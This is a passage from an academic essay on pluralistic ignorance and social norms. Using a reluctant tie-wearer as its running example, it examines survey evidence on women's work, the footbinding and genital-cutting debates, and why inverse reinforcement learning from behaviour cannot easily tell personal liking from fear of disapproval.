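| Earning an income or running a business at home | 94–95% | 92–94% |
| Any work outside the home | 45.4% | 40.5% |
| Running a business outside the home | 32.1% | 26.8% |
| Selling fish in a local market | 20.5% | 17.3% |
| Seeking health care without asking permission | 81.1% | 90.0% |

Most people living under these restrictions on women's work outside the home supported them, including most of the women. Iversen and colleagues suggest that villagers worry about women working alone, and that some may look down on selling fish. If so, what looks like one rule about keeping women at home could rest partly on concern for their safety, and people might drop it for jobs where women work together.

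Participants also guessed the most common answer in their village and were paid for correct guesses. Those who held the majority view usually knew it, whichever side it favoured, but those in the minority often thought that most of the village agreed with them. This error is false consensus, the tendency to assume that others share one's own opinion, and it is the reverse of pluralistic ignorance. Iversen and colleagues conclude that telling villagers what their neighbours think would do little to change conduct, because there is no hidden majority in favour of women working outside the home.

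They also describe the average misperceptions as small, but the comparison behind this claim is less convincing. They compared the share of people who approved of something with the share who guessed that approval was the most common answer. These shares can differ even if everyone is well informed. If 20 per cent of the women in a village approve of selling fish in the market and the rest disapprove, every well-informed woman will guess that disapproval is the most common answer, so the share guessing approval will be zero. Their finding that misperceptions were small is therefore not directly comparable with the Saudi results, for which participants guessed how many people agreed.

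Scholars have long disputed whether harmful norms such as footbinding and female genital cutting survive because their followers are trapped or because they approve. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) that both practices are conventions sustained by the marriage market. In China, parents bound their daughters' feet because families of eligible men expected it. A family that stopped alone would have harmed its daughter's chances of marriage, even if every family would have been better off if they had all stopped together.

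Footbinding lasted about a thousand years and then disappeared within roughly a generation. Reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Mackie argues that this worked because it removed the penalty for stopping, since daughters with unbound feet could marry the sons of other families that had stopped. He proposed that families that intermarry could end genital cutting by making similar promises.

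This theory predicts that few communities will stay between all families cutting their daughters and none doing so. Suppose the harm of cutting counts as 4 units for a family, and an uncut daughter's loss in the marriage market is 10 units multiplied by the share of other families who cut. A family then cuts if more than 40 per cent of the others do. Cutting will therefore spread to every family in a community above that level and disappear from a community below it.

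Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, a study of 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira, where families dye a girl's feet with henna when she is cut. They looked for henna on the feet of girls starting school to estimate how common cutting was without relying on parents' reports. The rates varied gradually from one community to the next rather than clustering near zero and 100 per cent, and families that cut lived alongside families that did not.

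If parents cut their daughters because they value the practice, a public promise by their neighbours to stop gives them little reason to do the same. Reformers would have to change what parents want as well as what they expect of one another. A machine that inferred from these parents' conduct that they favoured cutting might then be right about many of them, and it could not safely assume that nobody endorses the norm.

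The evidence from Sudan counts against the simple version of Mackie's theory, in which every family has the same threshold, but it does not rule out social pressure. If families have different thresholds, a community can settle at an intermediate rate, as in the office where one man stops wearing a tie and nine keep theirs on. A village might also contain two groups that do not intermarry, one in which everyone cuts and another in which nobody does. The village as a whole would then have an intermediate rate even though each group follows a convention. Counting the girls who have been cut does not show what their parents think. Some parents may approve of the practice, while others may dislike it but fear for their daughters' prospects without it.

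### What an anonymous answer measures

All the surveys depend on people giving researchers opinions that they would not give their neighbours. But people may also adjust their answers to what they think an interviewer will find acceptable. A Saudi man might tell an international survey company that women should be allowed to work because he thinks an educated person ought to say so. Or he might claim to oppose women's work because he worries that his answer will get out, in which case the survey would understate support. People may also answer to show support for their political side or to annoy the researchers.

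Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott tried to address this by presenting the main study as a general survey about the labour market and later running a list experiment in a national sample of about 1,500 men. The list experiment put support for women's right to work outside the home at 80 per cent, compared with 82 per cent when they asked directly. If the answers were spread as in the tie example, the margin of error with about 730 men in each group would be about 9 percentage points. The list experiment could therefore have missed a modest bias, but not one large enough to make minority support look like a majority.

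The survey of 60 countries needed a different check for distorted answers, because interviewers asked most of the questions by telephone and the rest in person. Some respondents guessed how many people "will say that they agree", and others how many "will truly agree". The average guesses were almost identical. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that people who distort their own answers would expect others to do the same, so widespread distortion would have produced a gap between the two averages.

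This assumption is questionable in a study of pluralistic ignorance. Someone who mistakes other people's conformity for conviction, as Bicchieri describes, could answer insincerely and still expect everyone else to answer sincerely. The check would then find no difference even if many people were hiding their views. The researchers have better evidence from a separate online experiment with about 1,000 Americans, in which a method that gave respondents more privacy found about the same support for priority in hiring as a direct question did. But a result about hiring in America is weak evidence of how people in other countries answer an interviewer's question about women's freedom to work.

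Small differences in wording can affect survey answers more than dishonesty does. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. The survey largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate support for women's work, but found markedly different patterns in answers about how such work affects family life. A student can sincerely believe both that women have a right to work and that children suffer when their mothers work. In Bangladesh, Iversen and colleagues asked about the wife in each household, whereas the Saudi question was about women in general, so some of the disagreement between the two studies may come from the question rather than the countries.

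The size of a misperception also depends on whose opinions people are guessing. Saudi men in the hotel thought that 63 per cent of the other men in the room would support women's work. Months later, the men who had not seen the result thought that only 44 per cent of randomly selected people in their neighbourhood would, but they were now guessing about different people and had no prize to win. Neither figure necessarily measures well the belief that affects a man's conduct, since he may care mainly about how his father or employer would react. Beliefs about national opinion can still influence beliefs about local opinion. When researchers corrected Texans' beliefs about American opinion on priority for women in hiring, the Texans also changed their guesses about their own state and their co-workers.

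Opinions can also change soon after someone has measured them. In a separate survey of about 3,500 Bangladeshi households, the share of men who supported women's ownership of fish ponds rose from 51.5 to 63.6 per cent between 2021 and 2023. Over the same period, women's support for women working full time in fish farming fell by more than 10 percentage points from 52 per cent. It is hard to explain both changes as people revealing views they had previously hidden, so some people probably changed their minds.

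Ross and Wang raise the more basic difficulty that surveys ask people to report attitudes in isolation from their normal social lives. They doubt that a preference is a fixed inner state to be uncovered. A man who tells an anonymous survey that he dislikes ties may sincerely defend them when a new colleague turns up without one. The survey shows what he says when nobody he knows is listening, but further argument is needed to show that this is what he really values.

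## What behaviour alone can and cannot reveal about endorsement

People may not say what they think in a survey, so a learner might ignore their answers and watch what they do instead. Suppose it can watch a man indefinitely as he decides each morning whether to wear a tie. What it can learn depends less on how long it watches than on how much his circumstances vary.

### Two men who wear ties equally often

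Let v be the private value to him of wearing a tie instead of an open collar, apart from what anyone else thinks. If he dislikes ties, v is negative. Let s be the social cost he expects if somebody sees him without a tie, and q the chance that somebody will. An open collar has an expected social cost of qs, so wearing a tie is better for him by v + qs. With only two options, the Boltzmann-rational model becomes

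P(comply) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(v + qs)))

Suppose β = 1 and two men work in an open-plan office, where q = 1. One is reluctant, with v = −1 and s = 3. His total is 2, so he wears a tie on 88 per cent of days. The other likes ties and expects nobody to mind if he goes without, so v = 2 and s = 0. His total is also 2, so he wears a tie equally often.

Rearranging the formula gives

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β(v + qs)

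The learner can estimate the left-hand side, the logarithm of the odds, by counting the days on which he wears a tie. In the open-plan office this gives v + s = 2, which is also true of a man with v = −10 and s = 12. Observing another thousand mornings would make the estimate of 88 per cent more precise, but it would not show how much of the total comes from liking and how much from fear.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that extra data cannot help in such a case. Suppose the learner has to decide whether to buy the man a tie for his birthday, which would please the keen man and annoy the reluctant one. Both men produce the same records, so any procedure that uses only those records is equally likely to buy the tie for either man. If that probability is 0.7, the procedure makes the right choice 70 per cent of the time for the keen man and 30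 per cent for the reluctant one. The two rates always add up to 100 per cent, so no procedure can be right more than half the time for both men.

Economists faced this problem before computer scientists did. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares inverse reinforcement learning with the methods economists use to infer preferences from sequences of choices. In both fields, choices reveal only differences in value between options, and researchers need further assumptions to infer a reward function from them. One common assumption fixes the reward of a single "anchor" action in every situation.

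That assumption can lead the learner to mistake fear of a penalty for a liking. If the learner fixes the value of an open collar at 0 everywhere, it will assign the tie a value of +2. The reluctant man's actual values in the office are −1 for the tie and −3 for the open collar. The gap is 2 in both cases, but the man dislikes the tie and wears it only to avoid the penalty. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong anchor can fit behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when circumstances change.

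A learner can make some predictions from the total alone. If the company paid both men half a unit a day to leave their ties at home, their totals would fall to 1.5 and both would wear ties on 82 per cent of days. The learner could predict this without knowing which man it was watching. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes travellers prefer. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A system can recommend good routes without knowing why drivers avoid a street, as long as the drivers it advises have the same reasons as those it learned from.

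### Watching him when he is alone

Now suppose that the man sometimes works on a Saturday, when the office is empty and q = 0.

| | Everyone can see him | Nobody can see him |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant man (v = −1, s = 3) | 88% | 27% |
| Keen man (v = 2, s = 0) | 88% | 88% |

The log odds are βv on Saturdays and β(v + s) on weekdays, so the difference between them is βs. Without β, the learner cannot find the exact sizes of v and s, but it can find their ratio and whether v is positive, which is enough to decide about the birthday present.

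The learner can estimate how the reluctant man would behave alone without observing him alone. If he wears a tie on 40 per cent of days when q = 0.2 and 80 per cent when q = 0.8, the learner can draw a line through the two log-odds and extend it to q = 0. With a third level of q, it could check whether the log-odds follow a straight line, as the formula assumes.

But the levels of q must be far enough apart. Suppose the learner sees the reluctant man on 1,000 days with q = 1 and 1,000 days with q = 0.9. His compliance falls only from 88 to 85 per cent, and the margin of error for v is about ±2.4 units, so the learner could not be sure that he dislikes ties. Data from 100 days when he is alone would reduce the margin to about ±0.4.

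It would therefore help if the learner could choose where to watch him. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this. The learner first watches an expert in each available environment, then picks the environments that would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. In the paper's tests, this greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed to learn a reward that carries over to new environments. Rawat and Rust cite the underlying theorem, by Cao and colleagues (2021), that two environments can identify a reward function up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. For example, an open collar leads to a cold remark in a busy office but not in an empty one.

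The same reasoning applies if we treat the man's colleagues as players in a game who choose how often to criticise an open collar. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers what an observer can learn about one player's reward when the other player's strategy never changes. The observer sees only how the first player responds to the average reward under that strategy, which may not be enough to predict how they would respond to another. Similarly, a learner that has seen only one level of enforcement may not be able to predict how the man would dress under a different one.

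*Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (Dvorak and Fischbacher, 2024) reports a version of this test with real people. In the experiment, 174 students at the University of Konstanz chose between pairs of paintings and between pairs of answers to factual questions. Each student made the first 50 choices in each task without knowing what anyone else had chosen. For the last ten, the student saw the choices of five others, who had chosen independently.

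The researchers predicted a student's preference between paintings A and B from how strongly she had preferred each of them to paintings C and D. They did not ask anyone to make the same choice twice, because people might repeat themselves to look consistent. Their model gives each option a private value and a social value that grows with the share of people the student expects to choose it. If she privately prefers A by one unit and expects others to split evenly, she picks B 27 per cent of the time. Her chance of picking B rises to 52 per cent if she expects three-quarters of them to pick B, assuming she would pick it 75 per cent of the time if she had no private preference.

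Students relied more on their private preferences when choosing paintings and more on other people's choices when answering factual questions. They conformed more when an outside evaluator looked at the six students' choices and picked one student to lose ten euros. They had a reason to conform even if there was no norm about paintings, because the evaluator was less likely to single out someone who had chosen the same as several others. The experiment shows that researchers can separate private from social influences if they measure choices before applying social pressure. A system that learns from records of ordinary life seldom has such a baseline, because most people were already living under the norm when the records began.

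Dvorak and Fischbacher also found that students differed greatly in how they responded to others, which is a problem for learners that pool people's behaviour. In an office where half the men are reluctant to wear ties and half are keen, 88 per cent might wear them on weekdays and 57 per cent on Saturdays. A learner that treated them as one typical man would estimate v at about +0.3, a mild liking for ties that no man in the office has. To discover the two groups, it would need data on the same men on both weekdays and Saturdays.

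A learner trained only to predict behaviour gains little accuracy by detecting the difference. If the reluctant man is alone on one day in a hundred, a model that always predicts a tie is right 87.5 per cent of the time, while one that accounts for his usually taking it off when alone is right 87.9 per cent of the time. The second model describes him far better, but ordinary measures of accuracy would barely show the improvement.

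He also has to believe that he is alone. His choice depends on q, his own estimate of the chance of being seen, and a system that records his behaviour may raise q. If he knows that the office camera works on Saturdays, recording him may prevent the learner from observing how he acts when he believes he is alone.

### A duty that operates in private

Someone who has internalised a norm may follow it even when he is certain nobody is watching, as many people may have done at Gächter and colleagues' red light. Let r be the weight of his sense of duty to follow the rule. Wearing a tie is now better for him by v + r + qs.

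| | Everyone can see him | Nobody can see him |
|---|---|---|
| Dutiful man (v = −1, r = 1.5, s = 1.5) | 88% | 62% |
| Mildly keen man (v = 0.5, r = 0, s = 1.5) | 88% | 62% |

The two men behave alike at every level of q, because v and r always enter the formula as a sum. Changes in who is watching show how much of a man's compliance depends on an audience, but not whether the rest comes from liking ties or from feeling that he ought to wear one.

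*The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (2026) avoids this difficulty by removing the private value altogether. Its players divide their income between money and a visible good that is useful only for comparing oneself with others. The experimenters vary how visible the choices are, to separate concern for how others see us from concern for how we see ourselves. A man who wears a tie alone could be protecting his self-image or wearing it for warmth. Because the good in the experiment has no other use, the experimenters need not worry that someone who buys it unseen simply enjoys having it.

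Changing the rule might distinguish the two men, even though changing the audience cannot. Suppose the manager abolishes the dress code, and the learner again watches each man on a Saturday. If the dutiful man's sense of duty came from the existence of a rule, r falls to zero and he wears a tie only 27 per cent of the time, while the mildly keen man still wears one 62 per cent of the time. But this works only if r falls to zero when the rule is abolished. A man who grew up believing that decent people wear ties may still feel guilty without one, and his behaviour would still match that of someone who likes ties.

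Even a correct estimate of v would not show whether he endorses the norm. He could enjoy wearing ties but think it wrong for an employer to require them, or dislike ties but approve of the dress code because it keeps better-paid colleagues from showing off expensive clothes. His sense of duty is also ambiguous, since it might come from approval of the rule or from guilt he would gladly lose.

The result in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* leaves room for other solutions, including a reliable statement from the person. *Why do Opinions and Actions Diverge?* (2025), which models how private attitudes and public behaviour diverge, suggests asking people how likely they are to stick to their own opinion when the majority presses them to conform. The answers would help a learner decide how much weight to give to someone's conduct. But they would raise the same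 doubts about honesty and wording that affect surveys, and some people may not know how they would behave under pressure.

### Mistaken beliefs about disapproval

The man responds to the disapproval he expects, which may differ from what he would actually face. Suppose the reluctant man believes that going without a tie would lower his colleagues' opinion of him by 3 units, when in fact all of them dislike ties and nobody would mind. He wears a tie on 88 per cent of days. If a poll of the office convinces him that s = 0, he will wear one on 27 per cent of days, even though v is still −1.

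A learner might mistake this for a change in his tastes. Even a learner that accounted for social penalties would misread him before the poll if it assumed what economists call rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the real probabilities. It would observe that nobody in the office punishes bare collars, set s to 0 and infer that v = 2. Rawat and Rust describe rational expectations as a strong assumption that researchers often use to identify rewards, and it fails by definition in cases of pluralistic ignorance.

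An observer who knows what rewards a person is pursuing can sometimes work in the other direction and infer the person's beliefs from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed each server wanted only to win the game, and inferred from their serves how they thought each direction of serve would affect their chances. That assumption is reasonable because the aim of tennis is clear. A learner studying the tie wearer knows neither his tastes nor his beliefs, and has to infer both from his conduct.

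*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an observer can predict about an agent without knowing how the agent believes the world works. Several sets of beliefs may fit everything the agent has done and yet imply different actions when circumstances change. A man who correctly expects his colleagues to disapprove and a man who wrongly expects it may behave identically for years, then react in opposite ways to a poll that reveals what their colleagues think.

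Experiments that correct such beliefs therefore provide evidence that passive observation does not. Among Saudi men who had underestimated their neighbours' support for women's work, correcting this belief raised sign-ups for the job service from 21.4 to 33.5 per cent. If one treats the men in each condition as a single person with β = 1 and counts not signing up as compliance, the pull towards compliance fell from 1.30 to 0.69. About 0.6 of it therefore came from beliefs that the correction changed. The remaining 0.69 does not estimate v, because the men may still have expected disapproval from people outside the room, and many of their wives already had jobs.

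This reading also assumes that the correction did not change private values. *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (2026) uses a similar model, in which people lose utility when they depart from what they think others consider appropriate, and news about others changes their actions by changing that perception. But personal values and perceived norms can also be related in that model, and if they are, a correction could change v along with s.

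### Rational compliers and bad planners

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how the man turns his wishes into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the behaviour has to infer both.

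Without further assumptions, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. Take a man who always wears a tie in company and never wears one alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's general constructions give at least three absurd accounts of him:

| How he plans | What he wants |
|---|---|
| He follows this routine regardless of what he wants | Nothing |
| He always does what is immediately best for him | To wear a tie in company and an open collar alone, each for its own sake |
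| He always does what is immediately worst for him | To wear an open collar in company and a tie alone |

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every complete explanation has to generate the man's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The absurd accounts add only a line or two to that program, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also adds very little, so a sensible account of what he wants is about as simple as its exact opposite.

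A sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. They acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. They limit their claims to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as picking the largest number from a list.

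People nevertheless infer one another's wishes all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that nobody could have derived these from observation alone. A learner would need similar assumptions. Simple ones can rule out the most absurd explanations. For example, assuming that people seldom seek out what they hate excludes the third account, but choosing between fear and liking takes more detailed assumptions.

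*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) presents a model of how people learn one another's values, and concludes more optimistically that an observer can recover the values behind a choice from the choice itself, in fine detail and with a sound estimate of the remaining uncertainty. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because the model starts with assumptions about which motives people may have and how those motives lead to choices. It suggests that an observer who makes such assumptions can learn a lot from behaviour. But if the list of motives left out fear of disapproval, the model would have to attribute the tie to other motives.

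The reluctant tie wearer presents a different problem from Armstrong and Mindermann's, which arises because people may fail to do what is best for them. He may be making no mistake. If a remark would lower his utility by 3 units and wearing the tie lowers it by 1, he is right to wear the tie, so even a perfect theory of human error would not help the learner.

The tie wearer's case is easier than Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in another respect. They stress that watching someone in more environments need not resolve their problem, because a strange enough planner can account for whatever the person does in each. If the learner may assume that the tie wearer is roughly rational, observing him on a few Saturdays can separate v from s. The dutiful man's case is closer to their problem, because his duty applies in every setting where the learner can watch him.

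Even with plenty of data, a learner can also go wrong by using the wrong model of the person. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how far someone may depart from the Boltzmann-rational model before a learner that relies on it draws false conclusions. If the learner only needs to know which actions are best, the model works for anyone who takes the best actions most often and every other action occasionally. If the learner needs to rank all possible courses of action correctly, the model can be wrong only about β.

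Suppose the learner ignores social costs and takes the reward to be v alone. The reluctant man's best action under v is to wear an open collar, but he does so more often than not only when qs is less than 1. If s = 3, then q, the chance of being seen, must be below one-third. Above that, he wears a tie more often than not, and the learner wrongly infers that he prefers ties.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training the learner on examples of behaviour for which the reward is already known, so that it learns directly how to infer rewards from behaviour. This could help with biases that affect many tasks in the same way. Applying it to norms would require reliable examples of people whose private opinion of a norm is known, and those are as hard to obtain as the answers the learner is meant to infer.

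### Whether social costs belong in the reward

A defender of revealed preference could reply that none of this shows a mistake in learning from behaviour. The reluctant man chooses between wearing a tie in peace and going without one and hearing a cold remark. He prefers the first, and his behaviour correctly shows this. People want respect from colleagues, and there is no reason to treat it as less real than comfort. An assistant that hid his ties because he privately dislikes them would get him into trouble. On this view, social penalties belong in the reward function, and the learner should describe situations fully instead of searching for a purer preference behind the behaviour.

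As an account of what the man prefers in the office, this is right. Whether it is enough depends on how the learner describes the situations, and an example from the economist Amartya Sen shows why. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he discusses a diner who wants as much cake as possible but will not take the largest slice on offer. With slices of three sizes, this diner chooses as follows:

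| Slices on offer | Slice he takes |
|---|---|
| Small and medium | Small |
| Small and large | Small |
| Medium and large | Medium |
| All three | Medium |

If a person never takes the largest slice on offer, an observer who offered him only two slices at a time would conclude that he likes small slices. But when a small, a medium and a large slice are all available, he takes the medium one, although he took the small one when the choice was between those two. No fixed ranking of the slices can produce this pattern. The Boltzmann-rational model cannot fit it either because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available.

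The defender can answer that a medium slice is a different option when it is the largest on the plate, because taking it looks greedy. This makes the diner's choices consistent, but the learner now needs nine values instead of three, one for each slice on each of the four possible menus of two or more slices. An ordinary ranking of the three slices allows only six of the 24 conceivable patterns of choice across these menus, while the separate values allow all 24. The learner can therefore describe whatever the diner has done, but cannot predict what he will do when the host brings out a fourth slice.

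Later economists instead modelled the norm and the preference separately. *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest* (Baigent and Gaertner, 1996) characterises the choices of someone who follows the rule in the title and otherwise takes as much as possible. If two slices tie for largest, this person will take one of them, which a liking for modest portions would not explain. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2009) treats norms more generally, as lists of options that a person may not choose from particular menus, and shows when choices under such a list are consistent with a stable preference.

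These accounts can explain the diner's choices with very few assumptions, and they show that norm-following is compatible with rational choice. But the observer has to know the norm already or guess it from the pattern of choices, and the accounts don't identify the motive. Sen allowed that the diner might fear looking greedy, or might be following a principle he learned as a child. If he were alone in the kitchen with the same slices, he could take the largest without fear of looking greedy, but he might still leave it if he were following a principle.

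A learner faces the same question when it carries a reward from a place with sanctions to one without them. Three learners could watch the reluctant man on weekdays and explain his behaviour equally well:

| What the learner records | Its prediction for an empty office |
|---|---|
| Wearing a tie is worth 2 | He wears one 88% of the time |
| Wearing a tie in this office, with these people, is worth 2 | None |
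| Wearing a tie is worth −1, and disapproval costs 3 | He wears one 27% of the time |

Each of the three entries describes a whole situation or part of one, and the learner cannot tell from weekday behaviour which to use. The second is safe but of little use in other situations. Only the third is both correct and applicable in other situations, and the learner can reach it only by seeing enforcement vary or by bringing in outside assumptions. The reply specifies where social costs belong in the reward function, but not how the learner can estimate their size.

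Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. Suppose somebody criticises an open collar on half of all days. Compared with a tie, an open collar is worth +1 to the reluctant man on a day without a remark and −2 on a day with one, an average of −0.5. A reward function that gave an open collar −0.5 every day would predict the same behaviour in this office. But in an office where nobody makes remarks, it would still favour the tie, while the man's true reward would favour the open collar. Skalse and Abate show that the standard models of behaviour cannot exclude such substitutes, and so cannot guarantee that a learned reward will recommend the right actions once their consequences change. By the paper's measure of distance, two rewards that fit the same behaviour can be as far apart as possible in the new environment, however small the change.

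That result concerns the worst case among all possible reward functions, and a learner with good reason to assume that remarks are what hurt could do much better. Skalse and Abate also find that, if people really are Boltzmann-rational, a learned reward ranks every course of action correctly in the environment where it was learned.

Delayed consequences create a similar ambiguity, since the man may wear a tie today for the sake of a promotion next year. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that behaviour fixes a reward function only up to a "potential", an amount attached to each state that a learner can add on arrival and subtract on departure without changing what the person should do. The learner can therefore choose a potential that moves the value of the promotion back onto the tie. Rawat and Rust give the extreme case, in which the learner sets the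 reward of each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For the reluctant man, this gives −0.13 for a tie and −2.13 for an open collar. This reward function fits his behaviour perfectly, but it implies that he would still wear ties if he were alone on a desert island.

Some critics would reject the reply even if the learner could estimate every term. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) accepts that preference-based models can represent norms, for instance through preferences about other people or preferences that depend on a person's role. It objects that such models reduce social meanings to private utilities and record the outcome of people's reasoning about norms without the reasoning itself. A model might assign the same utility to a man who follows a dress code because he thinks it is fair and a man who follows it because he fears his manager. The difference matters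 most when circumstances change, because an argument that the code is unfair could persuade the first man to stop following it but would not change the second man's fear.

A learner that models preferences over whole situations also lacks some of the evidence it needs to advise on the norm itself. Suppose ten reluctant men work in the office, and the company asks a system whether to abolish the dress code. If the system has credited each man with +2 for wearing a tie, it will estimate that abolition would make them 20 units a day worse off in total. If everyone stopped wearing ties and nobody minded, they would be 10 units better off. The men's daily choices contain no direct evidence about the effect of abolition, because each man can only choose whether to be the one without a tie. A secret ballot on the dress code would let them choose between an office with the norm and one without it.

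## Tests of learning algorithms on norm-governed behaviour

A learner that sees a man only on weekdays, when he wears a tie to work, cannot tell whether he likes ties or fears his manager. Computer scientists have mostly studied a different problem, how a machine can learn what a norm requires. Their experiments still matter for value learning because they show what algorithms infer from rule-following behaviour.

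### A rule that depends on the past

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) compares inverse reinforcement learning with a method that looks for rules. Its example is a robot that cares for a sick person. Once she consents to care, the robot should give it until she withdraws her consent, then stop until she consents again.

The robot's state recorded three facts: whether it had just given care, whether the person was now signalling consent, and whether she was now withdrawing it. Each signal had a 0.1 probability of occurring at each time step, so in 80 per cent of steps there was no signal and the robot had to follow the most recent one. The demonstrator was a program that planned its actions to obey the norm. In each of 500 trials, the learner watched 30 demonstrations of 30 steps, inferred a reward function with a standard IRL algorithm, and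 acted on it. In every trial it gave care without consent or withheld care the person wanted in 30 to 70 per cent of steps, which is about as often as if it had chosen at random.

Kasenberg and colleagues blame the Markov assumption, on which standard IRL relies. Under this assumption, what happens next and how much reward it brings depend only on the present state and action, so the best action depends only on the present state. If two moments look identical to the robot, but the person's most recent answer was consent in one and refusal in the other, no reward function of this kind can make the robot act differently in them.

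The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The state records what the robot has just done, so a robot could obey the norm perfectly, with no further memory, by repeating its last action until the next signal. The learner probably missed this solution because it assigned rewards to the six states rather than to the actions taken in them. In this simulation, the next state depends only on the robot's action and on chance, so any reward for states makes the same action best in every state, and a robot that always gives care, or never does, is wrong about half the time.

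The general point holds whenever the state leaves out something the norm depends on. Kasenberg and colleagues agree that designers could repair this example by adding the missing fact, the person's latest wish, to the state. But designers would have to know in advance which facts matter, which is almost the same as knowing the norm. They could instead record the robot's entire history, but no history occurs twice, so the learner could not apply what it learned from one moment to another. A learner might also work out for itself what to remember. Kasenberg and colleagues say their own method does this and other methods could too.

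Kasenberg and colleagues' method, norm inference, searches for a rule in a logical language with terms such as "always", "next" and "until". A good candidate rule is short, and the demonstrator obeys it much better than someone acting at random would. The language can express the consent norm, but they report no run in which their program found it. They say the program could find it in principle, though the search would take a long time.

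Kasenberg and colleagues also tried norm inference on demonstrators that followed no norm and moved around a grid of 16 cells to collect randomly assigned rewards. The program found rules anyway, and a learner that obeyed them often earned nearly as much as the demonstrator. Kasenberg and colleagues count this as a success because the rules predicted behaviour. But a program that always looks for norms can mistake a preference for one. A man who goes to the park every day because he enjoys it also appears to follow the rule "always go to the park". Neither the IRL learner nor norm inference separately represented whether the demonstrator approved of a rule.

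### Many people behaving alike

Watching several people makes it easier to tell a taste from a norm, because tastes differ from person to person while a norm applies to everyone in the group. Tan and Ong (2019) built a model on this idea in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*. In the model, a person's behaviour can depend on their own desire and on any norm shared by everyone in the same place.

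A learner can use such a model to decide whether an office has a dress code. Suppose that before it sees anyone, it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a dress code and that 30 per cent of men like ties. It also assumes that men wear ties with these probabilities:

| | Dress code | No dress code |
|---|---|---|
| Man who likes ties | 95% | 90% |
| Man who dislikes ties | 85% | 10% |

Averaged over both kinds of men, the chance that a man wears a tie is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.88 if there is a dress code, and 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.34 if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, each man in a tie multiplies the odds of a dress code by 0.88/0.34, or about 2.6. After n men in ties, the odds are

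(0.1/0.9) × (0.88/0.34)ⁿ

The learner can also update its estimate of whether the first man it saw likes ties.

| Men seen, all wearing ties | Chance of a dress code | Chance that the first man likes ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 22% | 69% |
| 5 | 93% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 32% |

After observing one man in a tie, the learner infers that he probably likes ties. After observing ten, it infers that there is almost certainly a dress code, because ten men choosing freely would be very unlikely to all choose ties. The dress code explains the first man's tie, so the tie is no longer much evidence of his taste. The estimated probability that he likes ties therefore falls almost back to where it started, even with no new data about him.

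This reasoning depends on knowing how common the taste is. If the learner had assumed that 95 per cent of men like ties, seeing ten men in ties would have raised its estimate of the chance of a dress code only from 10 to 22 per cent. People may also behave alike for a reason that is neither a taste nor a norm, as when everyone carries an umbrella in the rain. A learner that has to estimate both the taste and the norm from the same behaviour faces the identification problem again.

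Tan and Ong tested whether their model describes how people reason, but did not apply it to real demonstrators. They had 200 Americans read two short stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table instead of returning it. In the other, a pedestrian drops crumpled paper. In both, a bystander sees this and either objects or says nothing. Some participants estimated the probabilities that the model needs, such as how likely someone is to return a tray if there is a norm but they don't want to. Others used what the characters did to judge how likely it was that the norm existed and that each character wanted the tray returned or the paper dropped.

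Tan and Ong tested three versions of the model, whose predictions had average correlations of 0.91 to 0.94 with these judgements. A version without norms did clearly worse on the littering story, with a correlation of 0.77, but on the tray story it reached 0.94, as high as the version Tan and Ong favour. The evidence that people think about norms as well as desires therefore comes mainly from the littering story.

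When the bystander objected, participants became more confident that there was a norm and that the bystander wanted people to follow it. This is usually a sensible conclusion, but someone who criticises others only to look sincere, as in Willer and colleagues' study of the Sokal essay, would mislead them. Participants also expected people to have a stronger desire to return their trays if a norm required it. A learner that made the same assumption about ties would assign a higher probability to each man liking them as soon as it discovered the dress code.

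The model represents desire as a separate quantity, but desire is not the same as endorsement. A diner may want clean tables and still object to a rule that makes customers carry their own trays.

### How much weight a person gives to a norm

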